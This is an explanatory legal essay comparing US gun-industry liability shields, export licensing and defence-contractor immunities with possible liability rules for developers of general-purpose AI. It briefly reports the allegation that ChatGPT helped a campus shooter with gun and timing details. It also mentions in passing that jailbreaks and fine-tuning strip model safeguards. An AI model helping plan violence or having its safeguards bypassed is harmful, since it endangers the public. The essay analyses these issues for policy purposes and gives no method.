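# What Weapons Liability and Export Law Imply for Developers of General-Purpose AI

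## Why compare AI developers with arms makers?

Weapons liability is the part of civil law that determines when a company must pay for harm that someone does with arms it made or sold. Under arms export law, governments decide which foreign buyers may receive weapons and sensitive technology. Both deal with an old commercial problem, in which a company sells a lawful product knowing that most buyers will do nothing wrong with it but a few will use it to hurt people.

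Companies that build general-purpose AI models now have a version of this problem. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks; OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on such models. A model's developer is the company that trains it and releases it or sells access to it. *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (Brown, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the family of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI. On 3 December 2026 a group of 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers about customers who use chatbots to plan gun violence. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), the prosecutors want chatbots to withhold advice on building untraceable guns or buying a gun without a background check. They also want people to review risky conversations about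 firearms and refer serious threats to the police or to mental health teams. People have long asked gun dealers, too, to watch their customers and call the police.

### Lawsuits, licences and promises

After a harm, the injured person, or a dead person's family, can ask a court to make the company pay. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, governs such claims and needs no special statute to reach a new industry. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes tort liability as applying by default unless a law says otherwise, and adds that no US law protects software as such. The threat of having to pay should make companies careful in advance. The gun-control group Giffords complains that gun companies barely face this threat, because Congress gave them a liability shield (a law that bars or limits lawsuits against a class of defendants) in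 the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, or PLCAA. Other industries have shields too. In a law article, Grey lists those for airlines after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for social media platforms.

The threat of lawsuits can also backfire. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects it to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models. This is a problem because society now relies heavily on developers to find those dangers.

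An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a given recipient for a given use, and the exporter must get it before the transfer. For example, a company that wants to sell night-vision sights to a foreign police force must apply for a licence. Officials consider the sights, the police force and the country, and they can refuse. Shipping the sights without a licence is an offence even if nobody is injured.

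Once the goods have left, the seller and its government depend on the buyer's promises and whatever checks they can make. The buyer may have to sign an end-use certificate, stating who will use the item and for what, and agreeing not to pass it on without consent. Inspectors may later visit an army depot and count the rifles to check for diversion, which occurs when a controlled item goes to a user or use that the government did not authorise.

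### The tort concepts

Most of the argument about AI and violence so far concerns lawsuits, and it runs on a handful of ideas from tort law.

A court must first find that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. By default, people owe reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, as the legal publication Lawfare explained in 2024. Judges narrow this duty for ordinary sales. A car dealer, for example, has no duty to find out whether a customer holds a valid driving licence. Ramakrishnan quotes that example from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, whose drafters discussed car dealers and gun shops together. They reasoned that because both trades are socially accepted, a judge should consider the public consequences before letting juries decide whether a shop screened its customers well enough. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT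 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues in a suit over the Florida State shooting that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. A shopkeeper who mops the floor and puts out no warning sign is probably negligent if a customer slips. Under strict liability, people are liable however careful they were. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour who must pay when his dog gets through the fence and damages a car. Ramakrishnan holds that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

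A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, so every unit has it. A pistol that fires when dropped because of its trigger layout has a design defect, while a single pistol with a cracked part has a manufacturing defect. A chatbot that encourages suicidal users would have a design defect, if it has either kind, because the flaw runs through the whole product line. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours this route because it focuses on the defect rather than the developer's practices, which outsiders often cannot see. This route may not be available everywhere, since Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

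Proximate cause requires that the harm be a close enough result of the fault. Suppose a driver speeds through one town and reaches the next a few minutes early, where a falling tree hits the car and injures a passenger. The injury would not have happened without the speeding, but the speeding is not a proximate cause because the danger of falling trees is not what makes speeding careless.

A third party's crime can be an intervening cause, an event that breaks the chain between the defendant's fault and the harm. If a burglar attacks a tenant, for example, the landlord may not be liable, because the attack was the burglar's own act. But if the landlord had ignored a broken front-door lock after several break-ins, many courts would still let the tenant recover, because the lock was meant to prevent break-ins. Colin Doyle, who teaches at LMU Loyola Law School, told CBC News that the legal system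 generally disfavours holding a company liable for the independent acts of others. Developers can raise another version of this defence when a user "jailbreaks" a model by wording requests to get past its safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes allowing that defence only where the jailbreak was sophisticated. Otherwise, a developer could install weak safeguards and then blame the users who bypassed them.

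Aiding and abetting means knowingly and culpably helping another person commit a wrong. A locksmith who opens a house for a man he knows to be a burglar is aiding and abetting, but a shop owner who sells a crowbar to a stranger is not, even if he knows that some crowbars are used in burglaries. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) cites one such federal statute, which lets victims of terrorism sue those who aided the attack. For companies with millions of customers, liability under such laws depends heavily on whether they knew that a particular customer was dangerous or only that some customers were.

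Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares. The standard example is a factory that pollutes a town's river, and usually a government brings the suit. Cities, including Gary, Indiana, have tried the theory on guns. Gary sued gun makers in 1999, and they were still fighting the suit about twenty years after PLCAA became law. *Cynical Strategies To Subvert The Protection Of Lawful Commerce In Arms Act* (Commerford, 2026) cites this as proof of how stubbornly opponents try to get around the protection PLCAA gives gun makers.

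### What a developer releases

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model mainly as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, trace this generality to the way developers train such models. A language model learns by filling in missing words in a very large body of text, which builds an internal representation that can later be used for children's stories, computer code, legal drafting and much else. Other people can then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further for a narrower purpose, without knowing how the developer built it. The developer need not know what that purpose is.

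A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they contain what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so the comparison with weapons depends heavily on whether the developer keeps the weights to itself.

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents. Users send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights. According to Ramakrishnan, this lets the developer watch for suspicious patterns of use, ask for proof of age or profession before unlocking some abilities, train the model to refuse certain requests, and cut off a customer. None of these safeguards is fully reliable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tried, although the best-protected models took more time and skill to break.

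Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A user with modest technical skill can then remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer can neither monitor this nor take the model back. Developers still have respectable reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can study the model's inner workings, and a few large companies lose some of their control over the technology. There are also options between open and closed release. Anthropic, for instance, gave one powerful model to selected organisations, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more broadly.

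A hosted model is a bit like a gun rented at a shooting range, where the range owner keeps the gun, can watch the customer and can end the session. An open-weight model is more like a gun sold over the counter, except that the buyer can make copies for everyone else at almost no cost.

### Who draws the comparison

People compare the two industries for different reasons. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation that recommended states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, told clients of the law firm Jenner & Block, without arguing for the proposal, that it could lead to a liability shield like PLCAA or Section 230, the statute that protects websites from suits over what their users post. Tran (2026), in *Design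 Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, accepts as well established that companies are not liable for what third parties do with legally marketed products, but questions where the third party's conduct starts. It is clear who pulled a trigger, while a chatbot's answer comes partly from the developer's design and partly from what the user typed.

The same comparison can serve plaintiffs. *Operational Agency* (2026) presents a method for tracing blame through an AI system to the people behind it. The method is modeled on litigation against gun manufacturers, in which liability can depend on whether marketing and design foreseeably promoted illegal uses. An appeal to gun law therefore settles little unless the speaker specifies whether they mean gun makers' liability shield or the lawsuits that prompted it.

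Officials have reached for export law instead, most strikingly in June 2026, when a US export order took two Anthropic models offline.

Critics of the comparison tend to say that a chatbot provides words, often very ordinary ones. ChatGPT allegedly told the Florida State gunman about the basic features of certain guns, when the student union was crowded and what sorts of mass shootings attract attention. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) replies that asking when a campus is busy is not odd in itself. The Free Speech Center at MTSU adds that a developer, unlike a newspaper publisher, cannot read every sentence before it goes out, and might block whole subjects to be safe. This seems right as an objection to liability for any single answer. It is less convincing in the situation the prosecutors were writing about, where the developer hosts the model and could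 have looked at the whole conversation, and so could have seen far more than a shop assistant who sells one box of ammunition.

Generality is probably the harder problem. Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation because their uses share no common purpose or risk. Rules aimed at the model itself then rely on whatever is easy to measure, such as its size or the computing power behind it, which are often poor proxies for harm. Officials who draw up a list of missiles do not have this problem. Ramakrishnan makes the related point that the developer of a narrow medical model can foresee how people might misuse it, while the range of possible misuse of a general-purpose model is vast, which also makes the risk hard to insure.

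*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) revisits the debate over whether guns kill people or people kill people. The French thinker Bruno Latour rejected both slogans because neither the gun nor the person acts alone. Singhal criticizes developers' safety policies, and the laws built on them, for treating the model as the gun that kills. On this account, a society's safety from guns comes from the laws, liability, training and norms that govern the people who hold them. If so, the law around rifles may be worth studying even if a model is very unlike a rifle.

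### What to compare

Five features of that law have counterparts in the proposals for AI:

- Who is covered. Makers and dealers are the obvious candidates with guns. With AI there may also be a company that fine-tunes the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly adapts a model for diagnosing rare diseases, and doubts that any court would make the original developer pay unless it had reason to suspect the university.
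- What is forbidden. This might be a sale to a particular buyer, a feature of the design, a style of marketing, or doing nothing after a warning.
- What the maker must know. Every arms maker knows that some customers are dangerous. A rule that requires knowledge of a particular customer's plans catches far fewer companies.
- Who checks. Government officials decide on export licences. AI developers, as Singhal points out, largely write the safety thresholds for their own models. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral experts to do the checking.
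- What the maker gets in return. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, uses "carrot" for immunity that a company earns through outside audits and disclosure. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has a version limited to tort suits over misuse by users, which leaves developers answerable under statutes and for harm from their own use of a model. The price matters as much as the protection. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Fortune (2026) that an Illinois bill with OpenAI's backing would give developers near total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for "a very weak requirement".

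## What does the US gun makers' shield protect?

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) stops most lawsuits that blame a gun company for a crime someone else committed with its gun. It has six exceptions, and the biggest court disputes since it passed in 2005 have been about the one that allows suits against companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. The exceptions determine how much protection gun companies have, so anyone who wants similar protection for AI developers will also have to decide on exceptions.

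### The city lawsuits

In the late 1990s, American cities began suing the gun industry over the cost of gun crime. Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 gun stores and 4 distributors in 1998. It argued that the industry was causing a public nuisance, which left the city paying extra for its police, fire department and public hospital. New Orleans argued that makers were negligent in not using technology that would let only a gun's registered owner fire it. In *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), the Congressional Research Service counts plaintiffs representing 30 states in this kind of litigation.

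Judges disagreed about these suits. In 2002 the Ohio Supreme Court revived Cincinnati's case after a lower court dismissed it. In 2003, after a trial, a federal judge in New York found that the industry had created a public nuisance, but dismissed the case because the plaintiff, the civil rights organisation NAACP, was not entitled to bring it. That year a New York state appeals court ruled for the industry because, it held, gun makers have no duty to control what other people do.

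Senator Larry Craig, who sponsored PLCAA, called the suits abusive and said they did nothing to curb gun crime. Other supporters feared that a single successful suit could destroy the industry. Senator Jack Reed replied that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved gun companies. The small number of suits doesn't really address that fear, since one win by a city the size of Chicago could have cost gun companies more than hundreds of ordinary injury claims.

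An earlier version of the bill contained an amendment by Senator Carl Levin that would have let people keep suing gun companies whose recklessness or gross negligence was a proximate cause of a death or injury. Congress left it out of the final Act, so a manufacturer can be grossly careless about who ends up with its guns and still keep its protection, unless one of the exceptions applies.

### Who and what the Act covers

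The Act's central rule, which govinfo publishes in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, is that nobody may bring a "qualified civil liability action" in any federal or state court. Almost everything else depends on how Congress defined that phrase.

The Act protects only manufacturers, sellers and their trade associations. Manufacturers, importers and dealers need a federal gun licence to qualify, while ammunition sellers only need to be in that business. Unlike some shields for defence suppliers, the Act does not require an official to approve a gun's design first.

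The product must be a gun, ammunition or a component part of either. People still argue about which products qualify. Knighton (2026), in *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA*, reported for a gun-rights website in October 2026 that a judge had ruled that the Act does not cover magazines.

For PLCAA to apply, the suit must seek a remedy for harm that resulted from the "criminal or unlawful misuse" of the product, by the plaintiff or by a third party. The remedy can be money or a court order, and the plaintiff can be a city as well as a bereaved parent, because Congress defined "person" to include governments. If a rifle blows up in the hands of a hunter who is obeying the law, there has been no misuse and PLCAA doesn't apply. Unlawful misuse includes breaking any statute, ordinance or regulation on how people may use a gun, so it might cover a man who ignores a town ban on target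 practice in back gardens.

Congress also required courts to dismiss any barred suit that was already pending when PLCAA became law on 26 October 2005. New York City had sued a group of gun makers and wholesalers in 2000, and the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case that same day.

### The six exceptions

The following suits can go ahead even though a criminal used the gun:

- A victim can sue someone whom a court has convicted of transferring a gun in the knowledge that the recipient would use it for a serious crime.
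- A victim can sue a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously, and who then does. Selling a pistol to a customer who is ranting about killing his wife would be an example. The same exception covers negligence per se, where a court treats the breach of a safety law as negligence in itself. Neither part mentions manufacturers.
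- Under the predicate exception, a victim can sue a manufacturer or seller that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and so caused the harm.
- A buyer can sue for breach of contract or warranty, for instance if a rifle lacks a feature the shop promised.
- An injured person can sue over a defect in design or manufacture, if someone was using the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
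- The US Attorney General can enforce the federal gun laws.

The exception for defects does not apply when someone fires the gun through a deliberate act that is also a crime, because the law treats that act as the "sole proximate cause" of the harm. If a pistol has a defect that makes it go off when dropped, an owner who drops it and is shot can sue the maker. But if a robber aims the same pistol and pulls the trigger, his victim cannot recover by arguing that a better design would have prevented the shot.

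Courts normally decide case by case whether a crime breaks the chain of causation, as with the landlord and the broken lock. For gun designs, Congress decided in advance that it always does, which protects the maker. This rules out most of New Orleans's argument, because the main purpose of a gun that only its owner can fire is to stop a thief from using it. The argument could still work if a toddler finds a pistol in a drawer and fires it, because a toddler is too young to commit a crime.

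An exception only removes the Act's bar on a lawsuit. The plaintiff must still prove a claim under some other law, because Congress specified that the Act creates no right to sue.

### The predicate exception and the Remington case

To use the predicate exception, a plaintiff must show that the company "knowingly violated a State or Federal statute applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, and that this earlier violation (the predicate) was a proximate cause of the harm. Congress gave two examples of such violations: falsifying the records that gun companies must keep, and helping to sell a gun to someone who is legally barred from having one.

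Some cases fit the exception easily. An Ohio dealer allegedly sold 87 handguns to a trafficker in one transaction, including one later used to shoot a student. In 2012 a New York appeals court let the student and his father sue the dealer, the distributor and the manufacturer, because the plaintiffs had alleged violations of the federal law on gun records.

The outcome is much harder to predict when the broken law is a general one that doesn't mention guns. New York City relied on the state's criminal nuisance law, which applies to anybody who endangers the public. The city argued that a law is "applicable" to gun sales if a court could apply it to them, while the gun companies wanted to count only laws written expressly for their industry. In 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, rejected both positions. It accepted laws that expressly regulate guns, laws that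 courts have already applied to gun sales, and laws that clearly concern gun sales without naming them. The city lost because the nuisance law fit none of these categories.

The Sandy Hook families did better with another general law. In 2012 a young man killed 20 first graders and six educators at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, using a Bushmaster rifle made by Remington. Families of nine of the dead sued the rifle's maker, distributor and dealer. They argued that the companies' advertising broke the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law that bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The families complained that the companies had marketed the rifle to civilians for "offensive, military-style missions," according to *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Day Pitney.

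The families also had to connect the advertising to the killer, though they did not need to claim that Remington knew of him. They said that he had dreamed as a child of joining the army, which made him especially susceptible to military themes, and that he chose the Bushmaster over the other guns available to him because of its military image.

In March 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court voted four to three to let this claim proceed. The majority read "applicable" to mean "capable of being applied". It reasoned that states have traditionally used consumer protection laws to police the marketing of dangerous goods, and that Congress must have known this. It also thought its decision was consistent with the Second Circuit's test, since courts had applied the Connecticut law to gun sales before. Most of the families' other claims failed, according to Justia's summary, *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms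 International, LLC*. The NSSF (2019), the gun industry's trade association, objected to the ruling and praised the chief justice for arguing in dissent that the majority had read a limited exception too broadly.

Remington went bankrupt in 2018 and again in 2020, and in February 2022 nine families settled the case for $73 million before it reached a verdict. New Hampshire Public Radio (2022) reported that Remington's four insurers had agreed to pay all the coverage available. The company also let the families publish internal documents about how it marketed the rifle, according to *Sandy Hook families settle for $73 million with gun maker Remington* (Collins, 2022).

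So no jury decided whether an advertisement had influenced the killer, and the families might have found that influence very hard to prove. The settlement still suggests that getting past PLCAA helps even a plaintiff with a difficult case, because the company then has to hand over documents and its insurers have to consider what a jury might do.

### State laws written to fit the exception

If the predicate exception requires a statute about guns, a state can pass one. New York did this in 2021. Its law forbids gun companies to knowingly or recklessly endanger the public through unlawful or unreasonable conduct in making, importing, selling or marketing their products. Companies must also use "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep their products out of the wrong hands, including screening to prevent sales to traffickers, straw purchasers (people who secretly buy a gun for someone else)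 and people at risk of injuring themselves or others. State officials and private citizens can sue under the law.

The gun industry challenged New York's law before anyone had enforced it. It argued that federal law preempted, or displaced, the state law, and that predicate statutes must impose concrete obligations. If a law that orders companies to be reasonable qualified, the industry said, the exception would leave little of the federal shield. The Second Circuit upheld the law in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025). The law expressly regulates guns, which was enough under the court's own 2008 test. The court treated Congress's two examples as illustrations because the word "including" introduces them.

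This was a limited win for New York. The industry had challenged the whole law before it was enforced, so it had to show that the law had no valid use. The judges easily thought of one, a victim's suit against a company that knowingly skipped background checks and unlawfully sold the killer his gun. But New York's law also covers reckless conduct and does not expressly require proximate cause, while the predicate exception requires a knowing violation. The court left those problems for later cases.

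Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but objected to almost everything else about the law. He accused New York of trying to "jimmy a window" after Congress had shut the door, and pointed out that the state had more or less reused the nuisance law that failed in 2008, adding the words "gun industry member". He would have accepted only laws that give companies clear notice of what they must do. He also expected trial judges to dismiss suits quickly where the plaintiff could not show knowledge and proximate cause.

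The US Supreme Court refused to hear the industry's appeal on 15 June 2026. *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law allowing lawsuits against gun industry* (Stempel, 2026) reports that, by New York's count, at least nine states have laws designed to satisfy the exception. Chicago is suing Glock under one of them, the Illinois law. Its lawyers pointed the judge to the Second Circuit's ruling and said the Illinois law resembles New York's (City of Chicago, *Motion for Leave to File Notice of Supplemental Authority*, 2025).

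A refusal to hear an appeal doesn't settle the question for the rest of the country. In September 2026 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, allowed the industry's challenge to New Jersey's law to go forward. Turley (2026), in *Lock and [Re-]Loaded*, considers that law invalid on its face and thinks the courts may now agree.

Congress could also change the shield. The U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (discussion draft, June 2026) would expressly preempt state laws like New York's. A predicate statute would have to deal exclusively with "specific and concrete obligations" on how companies make, distribute or transfer guns. That list omits marketing, so a claim like the Sandy Hook families' would fail. Knowing violations of the federal arms export laws would still qualify as predicate violations. The draft would also add magazines to the protected products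 and make plaintiffs pay the legal fees of companies that successfully invoke the shield. Several of these changes, though described as clarifications, would reverse results that courts have reached under the present wording.

### Mexico's lawsuit

Mexico has very few legal gun shops, and its government says that up to 90% of the guns recovered at its crime scenes come from the United States. In 2021 Mexico sued one distributor and seven American manufacturers, including Smith & Wesson, Colt and Glock, in a US federal court. It mostly accused the companies of negligence, saying they had not taken reasonable care to stop traffickers from getting their guns. Everyone agreed that PLCAA would normally bar such a suit, so Mexico had to rely on one of the law's exceptions.

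It reached the predicate exception in two steps. First, some American dealers break federal gun laws by selling to straw purchasers who work for traffickers. Second, federal law punishes anyone who aids and abets a federal crime as if that person had committed it. So if the manufacturers had aided the dealers' illegal sales, they had violated a gun law themselves.

Mexico made three main allegations. It said the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, and refused to impose controls on their distribution networks, such as bans on bulk sales or sales from dealers' homes. It also said they designed and marketed guns, such as military-style rifles and a Colt pistol with a picture of the Mexican revolutionary Emiliano Zapata, to attract drug cartels. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that these allegations were enough for the suit to proceed, but all nine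 U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (June 2025).

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, started from the ordinary law of aiding and abetting. The helper must take some active step to further the crime and intend it to succeed. The help must usually be tied to a specific crime. A company can be liable for helping with a whole category of crimes, but only if its help is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to act is rarely enough unless the company had a separate duty to act. A merchant does not become an accomplice merely by knowing that some fraction of customers will misuse the goods.

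Kagan illustrated the test with two older cases. In *Direct Sales* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold morphine to a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An average doctor needed at most 100 grains a year, and this one was buying at least 30,000. The pharmacy gave him special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods, and carried on after the authorities warned that it was supplying lawbreaking doctors. The Court upheld its conviction.

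In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of a terrorist attack sued social media companies because ISIS had used their platforms to recruit and raise funds. The companies knew that ISIS supporters were among their users and allegedly did too little to remove them. The Supreme Court ruled against the victims. The companies had no special relationship with ISIS, and the Court described their dealings with the group as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", like their dealings with a billion other users.

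The gun manufacturers resembled Twitter much more than the pharmacy. Mexico itself had said that they sold to everyone on equivalent terms. They sold to distributors, who supplied the dealers, and Mexico had neither named the rogue dealers nor given good reason to think the manufacturers knew who they were. Kagan accepted that the companies probably knew that some dealers broke the law, and that they could have done more to find out which, but this indifference did not amount to helping. The design allegations did not strengthen Mexico's case, because many law-abiding people buy military-style rifles, and millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans might like pistols with Spanish inscriptions.

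The Court left open whether the manufacturers' conduct was a proximate cause of Mexico's losses. It also left open whether selling to a known rogue dealer on ordinary terms could ever amount to aiding and abetting, though it doubted this. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in a separate opinion that a plaintiff may need an earlier court finding that the company broke the law, which would make the predicate exception far harder to use. The Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* welcomes the ruling as a rebuke to gun-control activists but warns that it "leaves many doors open". Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* makes much the same point in its title.

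New York's law may offer one way past the shield. Mexico's complaint about distribution failed because the manufacturers had only failed to act, and aiding and abetting usually requires more. Where a state statute requires gun companies to use reasonable controls, failing to use them is itself a violation. The plaintiff then has to prove that the company knowingly broke the statute and that the violation caused the harm, but not that the company helped someone else commit a crime.

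### Ordinary tort law or a special immunity?

Supporters of PLCAA tend to say that it restates existing tort law. The NSSF's spokesman told Stempel that suing gun companies over crimes is like blaming a brewer and a car company for drunk driving. Craig denied that the bill was "a gun industry immunity bill". On this view, the Act mainly spares companies the expense of winning the same argument in city after city, and they remain liable for their own wrongs.

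The Mexico case gives this reading some support. Kagan took her test from general law and from a case about social media, so a company in any other industry would also have defeated the aiding-and-abetting claim. In 2003, a New York appeals court rejected a duty to control third persons without relying on PLCAA.

Senator Dianne Feinstein, who opposed the bill, said that it rewrote traditional principles, under which a careless company may be liable even if someone else is too. For negligence claims against manufacturers, hers is the better description of PLCAA. Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting, which is far harder to show than carelessness, only because PLCAA had blocked the claims it really wanted to bring. Without PLCAA, Mexico might well have lost anyway on duty or proximate cause, but a court would have had to consider the facts, as Ohio's highest court was ready to do for Cincinnati.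 If Congress was only restating the law, it is also difficult to explain the rule that a shooter's crime is always the sole cause, or the defeat of Levin's amendment.

Websites and airlines already had shields, so Feinstein overstated her case when she said that no other industry had such an immunity.

New York's lawyers offered a third reading, that PLCAA is meant to let legislatures rather than courts make the rules. Congress complained in the Act about a "maverick judicial officer or petit jury" expanding liability, and about people who use courts to get around legislatures. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson took this view in the Mexico case, reading the Act to leave companies open to liability only for breaking duties that elected legislators had chosen to impose. The Second Circuit found some support in the text both for this reading and for the industry's view that Congress wanted to end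 far-fetched liability altogether.

This third reading explains the predicate exception best, since it would otherwise be odd to shield an industry from liability and then let any state legislature bring the liability back. It fits the newer state laws less well. New York's legislators voted for "reasonable controls", but the judges and juries Congress had complained about will often decide what is reasonable in each case. Jacobs's demand for clear notice would solve this problem, but it would also let a company avoid liability for any careless practice that legislators had failed to foresee and write down.

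### What changed after 2005

PLCAA ended some lawsuits. New York City's suit lasted eight years before it failed because of the Act. Gary's suit survived for a long time, partly because the city had alleged that gun companies broke Indiana's gun regulations. It is much harder to know how many people never sued because a lawyer told them about PLCAA, since they don't appear in lists of decided cases.

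The limited evidence on the gun market includes a 2024 study by Mark Gius, cited by the Congressional Research Service, which found that PLCAA increased the production and sale of handguns but had minimal effect on rifles and other long guns. If lower legal risk caused the increase, it is unclear why production and sales of long guns changed so little, since PLCAA protects their makers just as much. Handgun sales may also have risen for other reasons.

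The same review cites no research on whether manufacturers changed their designs after 2005, or whether dealers became less careful about their customers. Theory would predict some loss of care, but its size is unknown. Dealers can still lose their licences or go to prison, and victims can still sue them for negligent entrustment.

PLCAA took effect nationwide on a single day, so researchers have no unshielded states to compare with shielded ones. If the laws in New York and elsewhere survive, they might eventually make that comparison possible.

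## What must defence suppliers do to earn protection?

PLCAA protects a licensed gun maker whether or not any official has examined the gun. Companies that build equipment for the armed forces, or sell technology for stopping terrorists, can also get protection from lawsuits, but only after the government reviews their products. The two main sources of this protection are the government contractor defence, which the US Supreme Court created in 1988, and the SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002.

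### The government contractor defence

In April 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, over the escape hatch, which opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut, and had a handle obstructed by other equipment. A jury, which also heard a claim about a faulty repair, awarded the father $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

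In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices agreed that state law cannot make a supplier pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

1. The US government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

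Justice Antonin Scalia started from a federal law that stops people suing the government over its officials' policy judgments. Choosing a helicopter's design is one such judgment, because officers may have to give up some safety for combat effectiveness. If juries could make the manufacturer pay for the officers' choice, the manufacturer would refuse to build the design or pass the cost on to the government through a higher price.

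The first two conditions ensure that a government officer considered the feature in dispute. Scalia imagined an official ordering stock helicopters by model number, which happen to have hatches that open outwards. The government has no real interest in that kind of hatch, so the manufacturer gets no defence. Similarly, if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, a state can still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can meet both requirements.

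Without the third condition, a supplier would have a reason to keep quiet about dangers, since a warning might lose it the contract and silence would carry no risk. But the condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about, which is a serious weakness because a supplier that runs fewer tests has fewer dangers to disclose. Justice William Brennan complained in dissent that a company could escape liability for a blatant defect as long as it had missed it. He also thought the government's approval might be only a "rubber stamp" from an officer without the expertise to spot the problem.

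The Court sent the Boyle case back for the appeals court to clarify whether a reasonable jury could still have found for the father. Brennan objected that Congress had considered several bills to protect contractors and passed none.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the defence. Fluor, a military contractor, supervised an Afghan worker at Bagram Airfield who turned out to be a Taliban operative. In 2016 he set off a suicide bomb that killed five people and wounded 17. The military had vetted him and approved his employment despite knowing about his past involvement with the Taliban. But it had also told Fluor to escort him around the base, and Army investigators found that Fluor's lax supervision let him borrow tools for making the bomb and go undetected for nearly an hour.

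Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered brain injuries when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor for negligence. The justices let the suit continue by six votes to three. They held that Boyle protects a contractor only when the government directed the challenged conduct. The dissenters feared that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, which would bring wartime decisions into court. Congress could still give contractors wider protection by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026).

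### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after the 11 September attacks, out of concern that companies would keep useful security technology off the market because one attack could bring ruinous lawsuits. Under the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), the Secretary of Homeland Security may protect products and services made, adapted or bought "for the specific purpose" of preventing terrorism or limiting its harm. Sellers apply to the Department of Homeland Security, which considers factors including whether the technology works, whether anyone would deploy it without protection, and how large the seller's legal risk is.

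The department offers two levels of protection. The lower level, designation, caps the seller's liability after a terrorist attack. Victims cannot win punitive damages, and they can recover for pain or grief only if they suffered physical harm. Courts also reduce awards by whatever victims receive from other sources.

To get certification, the higher level, a seller must carry out safety and hazard analyses and give them to the department. Officials then review the design to decide whether the technology will perform as intended, matches the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. A certified seller can use the government contractor defence even for sales to private customers. Courts must presume that the defence applies unless the plaintiff shows fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department, so a seller that was merely careless in its analysis keeps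 the defence.

The seller must carry as much liability insurance as the department requires, up to the most that private insurers will offer without unreasonably distorting the product's price. The required amount is also the cap on the seller's liability. Suppose the department requires $50 million of cover for an airport scanner, and a bomber who gets past it causes $400 million of harm. With designation alone, victims could recover at most $50 million from the scanner's maker, however careless it was. *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026) explains that the Act's protection extends to customers, so victims could not recover the rest from the airport on a claim about the scanner.

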